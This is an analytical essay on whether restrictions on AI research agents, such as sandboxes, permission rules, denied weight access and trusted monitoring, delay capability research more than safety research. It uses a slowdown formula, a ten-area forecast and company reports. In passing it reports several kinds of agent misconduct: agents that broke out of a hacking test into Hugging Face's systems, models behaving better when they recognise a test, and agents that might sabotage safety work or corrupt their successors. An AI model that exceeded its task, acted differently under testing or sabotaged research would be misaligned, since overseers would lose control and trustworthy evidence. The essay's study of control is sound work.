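# Do AI control measures slow capability research and safety research equally?

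## What are control measures, and when is their cost unequal?

A control measure is a restriction or check that a developer puts on an AI agent to keep its use safe even if the agent works against the developer. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works on a task by itself for minutes or hours. The companies that build the most capable models now give much of their own research to agents, and they restrict them because a badly behaved agent could do a lot of damage from inside the company. Every restriction has a usefulness cost, which is the useful work the company loses or gets late because of it.

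That cost can differ between capability research and safety research. AI agents do both, and a rule that badly slows one may barely slow the other. Capability research aims to make future AI models more able, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to understand them, or to measure and limit their dangers. The economist Li Gan (2026) draws nearly the same distinction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, and safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. Some projects do both, and people disagree about who should classify them. A tilt is a difference in usefulness cost that favours one kind of research over the other.

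### How agents work inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, divides building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two to three days.

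By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). At the start of the year, the agents mostly produced code for research and infrastructure. That work has kept growing, and agents now also do a good deal of technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. They do very little high-level planning. They also need steering, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

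Most projects still combine human and agent work, though the mix is changing fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure for the share of research and development that agents complete with only high-level supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Work like this requires a lot of access. Agents at the leading companies have access to production infrastructure, research pipelines and possibly the systems that train and test future models, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI that Help Net Security describes in *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could use such access to corrupt the development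 of its successors or to act outside the environment that its developers meant it to stay in. The second happened in 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking skill went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Testing a model beforehand is a weak guide to its intentions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have become better at telling a test from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A company can therefore have an untrusted model, meaning one that is capable enough to do harm and whose good intentions nobody has established. The company must choose its restrictions without knowing whether the model is well behaved, and those restrictions make the model less useful even if it is.

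### Four measures

The simplest control measure is to limit an agent's permissions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies keep a list of the actions their AI systems may take, sorted by how much human approval each one needs, if any. A permission rule can forbid an action outright, such as deleting a dataset, or hold it until a person approves it, in which case the delay depends on how soon someone reviews it. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as agents have produced more code. Permissions also tend to loosen. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe exceptions accumulating through decisions that each look sensible at the time, so that the rule causes less delay but also gives less protection.

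A sandbox is a closed computing environment. The agent can work freely inside it but can reach at most a few approved parts of the internet and the company's other systems. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of banning an agent from posting to the internet or from editing a computer's files. The agent may lose no time while working inside the sandbox, but when it needs something from outside, such as a software package or another team's data, it must wait for somebody to bring it in. A sandbox also rules out tasks that consist of acting on the outside world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nonetheless lists sandboxing among the things that further progress in agent safety will require, and lists trade-offs between capability and security among the difficulties.

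Denying access to model weights is a narrower rule. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run, alter or inspect it. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copies, and a thief could remove the safeguards. The developer may therefore let an agent use a model only through an interface that takes in a request and returns an answer. Much ordinary coding doesn't involve the weights, so the rule doesn't affect it. But the agent can't retrain a model directly or examine its internal workings, which prevents most of the work in a project that consists of those tasks.

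Under trusted monitoring, a person or a weaker model that the company believes to be safe reviews what an untrusted model does. How much this slows the work depends almost entirely on when the review happens. At OpenAI and Anthropic, Help Net Security reports, monitoring of internal coding agents happens after a session ends. OpenAI's review covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and arrives about 30 minutes later, so the agent never waits for it. OpenAI uses one of its most capable reasoning models as the monitor, so its system fits the definition of trusted monitoring only loosely. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them, as the technology news site SecurityBrief notes of the same system. That would be safer, but the agent would have to wait for each check. A one-second wait before each command would be a nuisance, while a half-hour wait would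 make most agents useless.

The delay from a stricter monitor also depends on how often it stops the work. OpenAI's system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, over tens of millions of agent sessions, and many of those alerts came from the company's own tests. A rule that halted an agent only on such an alert would rarely interrupt work, unlike one that held every action for approval.

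### A formula for the unequal cost

Suppose a project takes one unit of time when nobody restricts the agents. Agents account for a share *a* of that time, and everything else for the remaining 1 − *a*. Now a restriction multiplies the time of the agents' part by *k* and leaves the rest alone. The project takes

T = 1 − a + a·k

times as long as before. The same expression can be written as 1 + a(k − 1), which shows the extra time directly: it is the project's reliance on agents multiplied by the extra time that the restriction adds to their work. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole, applied to a slowdown.

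The numbers below are illustrative. They are not estimates of real projects.

| Project | a | k | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability project | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 |
| Safety project, same slowdown | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 |
| Safety project that needs forbidden access | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |

In the first two rows, the restriction slows the agents equally, but it delays the capability project more because that project relies on them more. The restriction therefore favours safety research. In the last row, the safety project still relies less on agents, but it needs something the restriction forbids, and the workaround triples the agents' time. The project now takes twice as long, so the restriction favours capability research. With these values of *a*, the two projects are slowed equally when the safety project's *k* is 1.8, and any higher value favours capability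 research.

Forbidding a task usually leaves *k* finite, because a person or a weaker model can do the task instead. *k* is then the ratio of the substitute's time to the agent's. In the case of Anthropic's crashing training jobs, a rule barring Claude from the cluster would have turned two hours of work into two to three days, a *k* of about 8 to 12 counting eight-hour days. If such tasks made up a tenth of a project's time, the rule would add 70% to 110% to the total. So a ban that affects only a small part of a project can delay it more than a mild slowdown of nearly all of it.

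The quantity *a* is a share of time, but most published figures are shares of output. An agent that writes 80% of a project's code in an afternoon may account for very little of the time in a two-month project. The time that a training run spends on the chips also belongs in 1 − *a*, unless the restriction affects the run too.

The formula also assumes that everyone waits while the agents wait. In practice, researchers will often turn to something else, which makes the true delay smaller. But someone has to give the approvals, and this takes hours from the human part of the work, which the formula holds fixed. If requests arrive faster than people can clear them, a queue forms and *k* grows with it. Even so, the cost depends on two quantities, and a project can do well on one and badly on the other.

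### Slower projects, slower fields and the ratio between them

A field can slow down much less than its projects do. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks, including computing power. A field is compute-bound when a shortage of computing power limits its pace more than a shortage of researchers' work. In such a field, an agent's delay may barely slow progress, since its experiment would have waited for chips anyway.

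In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about gains from one of Anthropic's models, Redwood Research guesses that making the human work about five times faster would make AI progress as a whole about twice as fast. Anthropic thought a doubling would take far more. If Redwood's guess describes a smooth curve that also holds for slowdowns, then making all the work take 1.4 times as long would cut the pace of progress by about 13%, rather than the 29% that a simple reading of the formula suggests. This is a rough extrapolation, and the curve could well differ between capability and safety research.

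Companies also move resources to other work when a control measure restricts a model. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, and the total across those training workloads barely changed. OpenAI measured computing power rather than findings, so the effect on progress is unclear, and the 59.2% fall doesn't show that research slowed.

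A restriction that slows all research can raise, lower or leave unchanged the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is proportional to the speed of projects, and that a company would normally finish 20 safety projects during the 100 capability projects that lead up to some dangerous new ability. If a restriction makes every project take 1.4 times as long, the ability arrives later, but the company still finishes 20 safety projects by then. If capability projects take 1.4 times as long and safety projects take 1.25 times as long, it finishes about 22. If capability projects still take 1.4 times as long but safety projects take twice as long, it finishes 14, and is less prepared for the danger, at least in terms of research, than if it had imposed no restriction. The restriction may still have been worthwhile because of the harm it prevented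 in the meantime.

The ratio may matter more than the total, mainly because many of the dangers arrive with particular capabilities and not on particular dates. The outcome therefore depends on how much people know about safety by the time each capability appears. In Gan's model, slowing capability research helps because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level. The general idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it differential technological development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues likewise want companies to track safety progress relative to capability progress, separately from the overall rate. One of their concerns is that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure.

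Slowing everything equally can help even if the ratio stays the same, because laws and institutions take years to adapt. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for both steering in the right direction and going slowly enough to do it safely. But slowing down can also add risk. Gan counts part of the danger by the month, since a model in use has repeated chances to do harm, and slower progress means more months at each level of risk.

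Slowing one kind of work can also change the ratio by freeing people for the other. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Fixing security holes is not quite safety research, and the delay was not a restriction on an agent, but a control measure that stalled a capability project could free people in the same way. The formula would not include this effect because it assumes that everyone stays on their original task.

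A good ratio inside one company is worth less if its competitors carry on unrestricted. If a rival reaches the dangerous capability on its old schedule, the restricted company's safety projects still take 1.25 times as long, so fewer of them are ready in time, and the larger delay to its own capability projects does little to make up for that. The ratio is probably the better guide for a measure that binds every leading developer, but for a company acting alone, the speed of its safety research may matter just as much.

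## How does capability research differ from safety research as work?

How much a restriction slows research depends on how much of the project agents do and what they need to do it, and both vary with the kind of research. All AI research goes through broadly the same steps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use one list for capability and safety research: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The two areas differ in how long each step takes and how easily a researcher can tell whether it worked.

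### What researchers do in five areas

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers who work on pretraining methods look for changes to the model's design, data or training procedure that produce a better model from the same computing power. They usually try an idea on small models and then on larger ones, since some improvements disappear as models grow. The results are fairly easy to judge, because a better model predicts unseen text more accurately, but they take a long time to get. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions how long it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. AI researchers interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?* expected that the time experiments take would hold back progress even if AI supplied plenty of thinking. Large runs also involve watching for problems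 and keeping big clusters of chips working, which are among the more than sixty AI research tasks listed in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

Researchers working on training efficiency try to train the same model for less money. An engineer might rewrite code that runs on the chips, check that its output hasn't changed and time it against the old version. Few kinds of research seem to suit an AI agent better, because many of these tests take minutes and give a number that leaves little to dispute.

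Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. They might guess that a certain part produces a certain behaviour, switch that part off and see whether the behaviour goes away. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power, and because researchers can test many of its claims through such interventions. Saying what a part of the model represents is harder. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts tasks in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) by how soon AI will take them over. It places this kind of interpretation one step later than training the tools that find the parts.

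Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do serious harm, or could do something that makes serious harm more likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wanted to know whether agents could take over the work of AI researchers, so its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compares agents with human experts on research problems, under equivalent conditions and resources. Much of the work on such a test is engineering: writing the tasks, building the environment and running the agent many times. Finding the experts is slower, and somebody still has to decide whether a score means that the model is dangerous.

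Alignment theory involves few experiments. Its researchers try to turn vague worries into precise questions. For example, they might try to define "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims, so exactly that a test for it would measure the right thing. Africa, who gives this example, thinks most of the research agendas in Africa's own group are held back by the difficulty of finding such questions, not by carrying out the work. Three of the five explicitly lacked the right questions. AI can suggest twenty definitions, but a person has to choose, and Africa expected AI to bring only about a twofold gain in this work within 18 months. Models have since become much better at mathematics, which helps a great deal once somebody has stated the right theorem.

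Most research areas mix routine and open-ended work. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take up relatively little of a project's time. All the researchers interviewed expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years. Open-ended work is harder for agents, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that they cannot yet do it by themselves. So a capability project that depends on a new idea may be harder to automate than a safety project that runs a known test on a new model.

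### A forecast for ten areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI, compares the two kinds of research area by area. Its author tried to forecast the order in which AI will make ten areas ten times faster, so that each makes ten years of progress at today's pace in one year, but did not forecast dates. The author thinks the conclusions would be about the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

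Each area gets a rating from 1 to 10 on seven factors, and a higher rating means that AI can speed the area up more easily. Areas with short tasks rate highly, and routine engineering rates higher than work that needs new insight. The data factor measures how many papers and how much code an AI could learn from, and the feedback factor measures how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. An area rates highly on compute if a shortage of labour limits it more than a shortage of computing power does. A high rating on scheming means there is little danger that AIs secretly pursuing their own aims would do the research badly on purpose. The last factor is how much AI companies want to automate the area.

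To produce the ratings, the author skimmed papers and AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. For data, the author also counted papers on Google Scholar, and for insight, had a small Claude model rate ten papers per area. The author then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings and averaged them with the human ratings, giving the human judgement five-thirds the weight of the models' combined view. The work took about a week. The table gives the ratings to one decimal place, and the result is their weighted average.

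| Area | Task length | Insight | Data | Feedback | Compute | Scheming | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Interpretability | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.76 |
| AI control | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.78 |
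| Dangerous-capability tests | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 5.93 |
| Safety average | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.21 |
| Pretraining methods | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.21 |
| Data generation | 6.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.22 |
| Agent scaffolding | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.35 |
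| Training efficiency | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 7.09 |
| Capability average | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 6.45 |

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check, and AI control is research that produces control measures. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on task.

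The averages differ by 1.24 points in favour of capability research. Clearer feedback adds 1.18 points to this gap, but capability research's greater dependence on computing power subtracts 1.05, so the two factors with the largest weights almost cancel. Most of the rest comes from capability work being more routine (0.38), the smaller danger of sabotage (0.34) and companies' stronger incentives (0.30). Data adds 0.08 and task length almost nothing. Sabotage and incentives, which have little to do with how researchers spend their days, account for about half of the gap. Without those two factors it would shrink to 0.66.

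The author warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, which are quite uncertain. For example, the author halved the initial weight on scheming because they weren't sure that scheming will be a problem. The weights affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Capability research stays ahead if scheming is given no weight, and also if feedback is given none, though then by only 0.08. The weight on compute would have to more than double to put safety research ahead. But two or three changes together could reverse the result. The ratings are probably a bigger weakness than the weights, since the ratings come from one person and three chatbots.

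The author also lists factors the forecast leaves out, such as how much of the work people can do in parallel, where a project has to wait for a human, what happens when AI automates only part of a job, and whether researchers move to other areas. If a big advance in AI speeds up everything at nearly the same time, the order won't matter much.

Scores vary more among the areas within safety research, and among those within capability research, than between the two groups' averages. The safety areas range from 4.04 for alignment theory to 5.93 for dangerous-capability tests, and the capability areas from 5.37 for pretraining methods to 7.35 for agent scaffolding. Three of the five safety areas, including AI control at 5.78, score above pretraining methods. Knowing that a project is "safety research" therefore helps only a little in predicting how far agents can speed it up. It would be more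 useful to know whether the project has a clear measure of success and how long its experiments take.

### Objections to the forecast

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the forecast gets task length wrong. Today, a capability researcher can learn a lot by watching an AI do tasks that take minutes or hours. Later AIs will excel at tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months, which Shah thinks will make research very awkward. Many areas of alignment research could continue using short tasks.

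The author was willing to defer to Shah, who sees more of this work, but asked why capability tasks would be longer, whether large evaluations and pretraining runs were the reason, and whether the argument held for every area. Shah answered that capability research ultimately tries to get more capability for a given cost, so its researchers usually have to measure capability. If an AI does well at most tasks that take a week, the obvious test of a new version also takes a very long time, and researchers must find a way to speed it up or a quicker substitute. Shah made exceptions for training efficiency, where the model's capability stays the same, and for pretraining, where accuracy at predicting text is already a good substitute. On reflection, Shah thought the point belonged under feedback rather than task length.

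That concession matters because feedback has two and a half times the weight. Shah's argument applies to post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. If the feedback ratings for all three fell to the safety average, the gap between capability and safety research would halve, to about 0.6. Even the lowest possible feedback ratings would leave capability research slightly ahead, so the objection weakens the forecast but does not overturn it, at least given the author's other numbers.

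Another commenter asked whether safety researchers just had more easy discoveries left to make with short experiments. Shah was making a stronger claim, but would not call safety work inherently short. The natural way to find out whether an AI is safe would be to give it enough power to take over and see whether it does. That test would take an extremely long time and nobody could ever run it, so safety researchers have always relied on substitutes, many of which happen to be quick, though how good they are is a separate problem.

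The forecast assumes that capability research needs less creativity than safety research, but one commenter objected that this may hold only for improvements to the current kind of language model. The transformer, the design behind today's models, came from a new idea, and the forecast has no category for work like that. The author agreed that the forecast would matter much less if AI progress came to depend on a new approach.

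Cirstea, also writing on a forum, disputes the direction of the forecast and argues that published results are already stronger for automated safety research than for automated capability research. In one example, AI agents discovered new methods of attacking language models, which developers can use to find weaknesses. In a later example, from August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure that benchmarks can measure, such as deception. The agents' best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability methods secret, so published work is a biased sample. In both examples, the agents also had a clear score to improve, which fits the forecast's view that feedback is important but shows that some safety research has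 plenty of it.

### One interpretability team's speed-up

The forecast rates whole fields, but the ease of automation can also change within a single project. The interpretability researcher Dan Braun described such a case in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, posted on LessWrong in June 2025. Braun's team was developing parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. The team had spent most of its time repeating one cycle. The researchers tried their current method on toy models (tiny models built for experiments) under many different settings, looked at the measurements and graphs, and thought about what might be going wrong. Then they ran more settings or changed the training procedure.

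The team had more than twenty possible training objectives and many smaller choices, so testing every combination at once would have taken too long and produced results that were hard to interpret. Braun estimated that AI had made the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in the most recent month or two. Braun expected that another 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, would make it 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier. Many agents would each go through the loop a few times, and the researchers would review some of the results and tell them where to look next. Braun thought designing good changes to the method was too difficult for the models of the time, so most of the gain would come from running and analysing the tests.

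Two months later, Braun lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Its test runs had gone from less than an hour to more than three, and the measurements had become harder to interpret. The researchers spent less time trying small variants and more time thinking about which variants made sense. Braun still believed the original figure was right for the earlier work, but concluded that this work had been a poor guide to safety research as a whole.

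Braun's figures are one researcher's impressions, and the 3 to 5 was a prediction. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this gap because people with AI take on extra tasks that are quick but not very important. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Braun's figures are also out of date, because today's agents are far more capable than those of 2025. But the longer experiments and vaguer results behind the fall would slow an agent in any field, and safety researchers who study real models will keep encountering both.

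### What this implies for restrictions

This evidence is about how easily AI can speed up research, not about what happens when a company restricts the agents. It applies most directly to a complete ban. If agents make a project three times as fast and the company then forbids them, the project takes three times as long, provided that the people who used to do the work are still there. So if the forecast is right, a ban on agents would eventually slow capability research more than safety research.

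Restricting AI agents slows research less than banning them, but both often slow the same projects most. Suppose two projects would each take 100 days without agents. In the first, agents can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, so the project takes 28 days, including 8 for the agents' work. In the second, agents can do only 40 days' worth at that speed, so the project takes 64 days, including 4 for the agents' work. A ban would make the first project take about 3.6 times as long and the second about 1.6 times as long. A check that doubles the agents' time would lengthen the first project by 29% and the second by 6%.

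This ordering depends on the restriction affecting agents in both projects equally, and often it won't. A ten-minute wait for approval triples the length of a five-minute test but adds only about 6% to a three-hour one. Quick tests make training efficiency research easy to automate, but they would also make it vulnerable to such a rule. The seven factors also leave out access. Interpretability scores well below training efficiency in the forecast, but a rule that kept agents away from model weights could easily slow interpretability more.

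The scheming factor may even have the opposite effect. The author rated the safety areas 1 or 2 on it because a misaligned AI might sabotage safety research in particular. A control measure that prevented this would make the agents' safety work more useful, which is part of why the author recommends investing in control. This benefit would offset some of the usefulness lost to control measures, mainly in safety research.

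The forecast is therefore best used as a rough guess at which projects will rely most on agents, with scaffolding and training efficiency near the top and alignment theory at the bottom. Actual figures would be better, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams. Such figures would also need regular updating, because the effect of a restriction can vary even within one research agenda. Braun estimates that a ban on agents with good tools would have made the team's work on toy models take 3 to 5 times as long, but its work on real models only 1.5 to 2 times as long.

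## Do restrictions weigh more on large training runs?

The training run that produces a new model is usually the largest single job in capability research, and control measures plausibly slow these runs more than they slow safety research. To engineer a large run, an agent needs the company's main computing cluster, its shared production code and often the newest model's weights. It also has to fix failures quickly, because thousands of chips sit idle until it does. A cautious company would probably restrict access to the cluster, code and weights first. Many safety experiments don't need that access because they fit on a few chips and use a small open model (one whose weights anybody can download), so an agent can do nearly all the work inside a sandbox.

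In April 2026 Anthropic published a safety experiment of about this size, in which a group of Claude agents tried to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Pretraining, by contrast, can take months and tens of thousands of chips, according to 2024 comments by Amodei reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

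### One run, from data to a crash

The delays described here are inferences from what the work involves, not measurements. A training run starts with engineers collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out what they don't want the model to learn. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. An agent can write and test this code in a sandbox on a sample of the text, so the sandbox causes little delay until somebody has to process the full collection. A permission rule might require approval before the agent overwrites shared data, which adds a wait or two to a job that lasts days. The company may still want a trusted reviewer to read the code closely, since an agent with bad aims could use the data to influence the next model.

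Researchers then try changes to the training procedure on small models. At this stage a capability project looks much like a small safety project, and most restrictions affect both similarly. Restrictions begin to affect them differently when a successful change has to go into the production code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If the company did not trust that model, trusted monitoring would require people or a weaker model to check the code as well. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the extra checking could easily be the longest delay before the run begins.

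Starting a large training run requires access to the main cluster, which a permission rule can reserve for people. Waiting for one approval adds little delay to a run that lasts months. After that, an agent can follow the run by reading measurements, such as how well the model predicts text or whether a machine has become slow. The agent doesn't need the weights for this, and a monitor that reviews its session afterwards doesn't slow it down. Denying the agent access to the weights matters more if the measurements look wrong and somebody has to examine the partly trained model.

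Restrictions matter most when a run crashes. A run periodically saves its state, including the weights, so that it can restart from the last saved copy. Ordinary software can often replace a broken machine and restart the run, but if the cause is unfamiliar, somebody has to investigate while the chips sit idle. All four control measures can hinder that investigation. A sandbox keeps the agent off the cluster where the fault is. An agent denied access to the weights can't check whether the saved copy is damaged. A permission rule, or a monitor that checks commands in advance, delays every attempted fix, and there may be many, as when Claude traced the crashes in Anthropic's training jobs by changing one setting at a time.

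Suppose an investigation takes 20 attempts over two hours, and each attempt must now wait ten minutes for approval. The investigation would then take five hours and 20 minutes, so *k* would be about 2.7. If 20,000 chips stand idle for the extra 200 minutes, at $2 per chip per hour, the wait costs about $133,000, roughly seven times the computing bill for the agents' whole project on weak supervisors. The wait would lengthen a 90-day run by only 0.15%, but the company would still have a strong financial reason to exempt crash repairs from the rule.

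It is harder to say how much of this work agents do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged that Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than the human in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models gave useful advice but could not yet replace the engineers.

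METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the company's research as a whole similarly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Because a large training run takes so long to compute, the agents' work may account for only a small share of its total time, even if they write nearly all the code.

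A restriction can also explicitly target this kind of work. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his blog from the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the card, Anthropic had made Claude less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure. The programmer Jeremy Howard objected that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should prevent its own organisation from using that model. Such a rule, applied inside a company, would slow large training runs but leave most small safety experiments unaffected. A safety team that trained its own large models would need an exemption.

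### Waiting for chips anyway

The argument so far assumes that when agents finish their work late, the training run is delayed too. In a field limited by compute, it often isn't, because the project would have had to wait for chips anyway.

Even without a queue for chips, the slowdown formula gives a smaller difference between large runs and small experiments than one might expect. Suppose agents account for 30% of the time in a large run, and a restriction doubles the time they need (*k* = 2) because so much of their work requires approval. The project takes 0.7 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 times as long. A small safety experiment might rely on agents for 80% of its time but have a *k* of only 1.3 under the same rule. It takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.24 times as long. These numbers are illustrative, but they favor the argument that restrictions weigh more on large runs, since the rule adds 100% to the agents'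 time on the run and only 30% on the experiment. The two projects are still delayed almost equally, and if the run's *k* were 1.8, the delays would be the same.

A queue for the cluster can change the result. Suppose the run needs 100 days, of which agents spend 20 on preparation and 10 on repairs, and another model occupies the cluster until day 40. Without the restriction, the agents finish preparing on day 20, wait 20 days for the cluster, and the project ends on day 120. With the restriction, they finish preparing on day 40, when the cluster becomes free, so only the repairs delay the project, which ends on day 130. That is 1.08 times as long, so the restriction now favours capability research, even though it slows the agents on the run far more.

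Small experiments get less of this protection because a few chips are usually easy to find, and safety research depends much less on computing power, according to the forecast discussed earlier. Delaying an agent therefore tends to delay the experiment too, unless the safety team has so few chips that its experiments must wait for them anyway.

Large runs are also only part of capability research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not directly affect the weights in a public product, which the paper counts as experiments. Some of those experiments were presumably large and needed the same access. Still, a rule that slowed only the final runs would not affect most of that computing power.

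### Do chips or researchers limit progress?

The objection depends on how easily computing power and researchers' work can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

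Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But as models grow, an experiment that resembles the newest model needs more computing power too. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

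The data are too weak to settle which version is right, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI suggests that research used closer to nine times as much computing power as training in 2024, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

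Even if labour and computing power were perfect complements, slowing the agents could still reduce research effort, depending on which input is scarce. The table illustrates how a 30% cut in total research labour, human and AI, would change research effort in Whitfill and Wu's formula, assuming labour and computing power have equal weight.

| | Labour and chips in balance | Twice as much labour as that |
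|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 30% less | No change |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 16% less | 19% less |

When chips are scarce, slower agents leave the pace of research unchanged only if the company has labour to spare. Companies probably have spare labour more often now than in the years the data cover. Anthropic reports that work with highly capable models has produced far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

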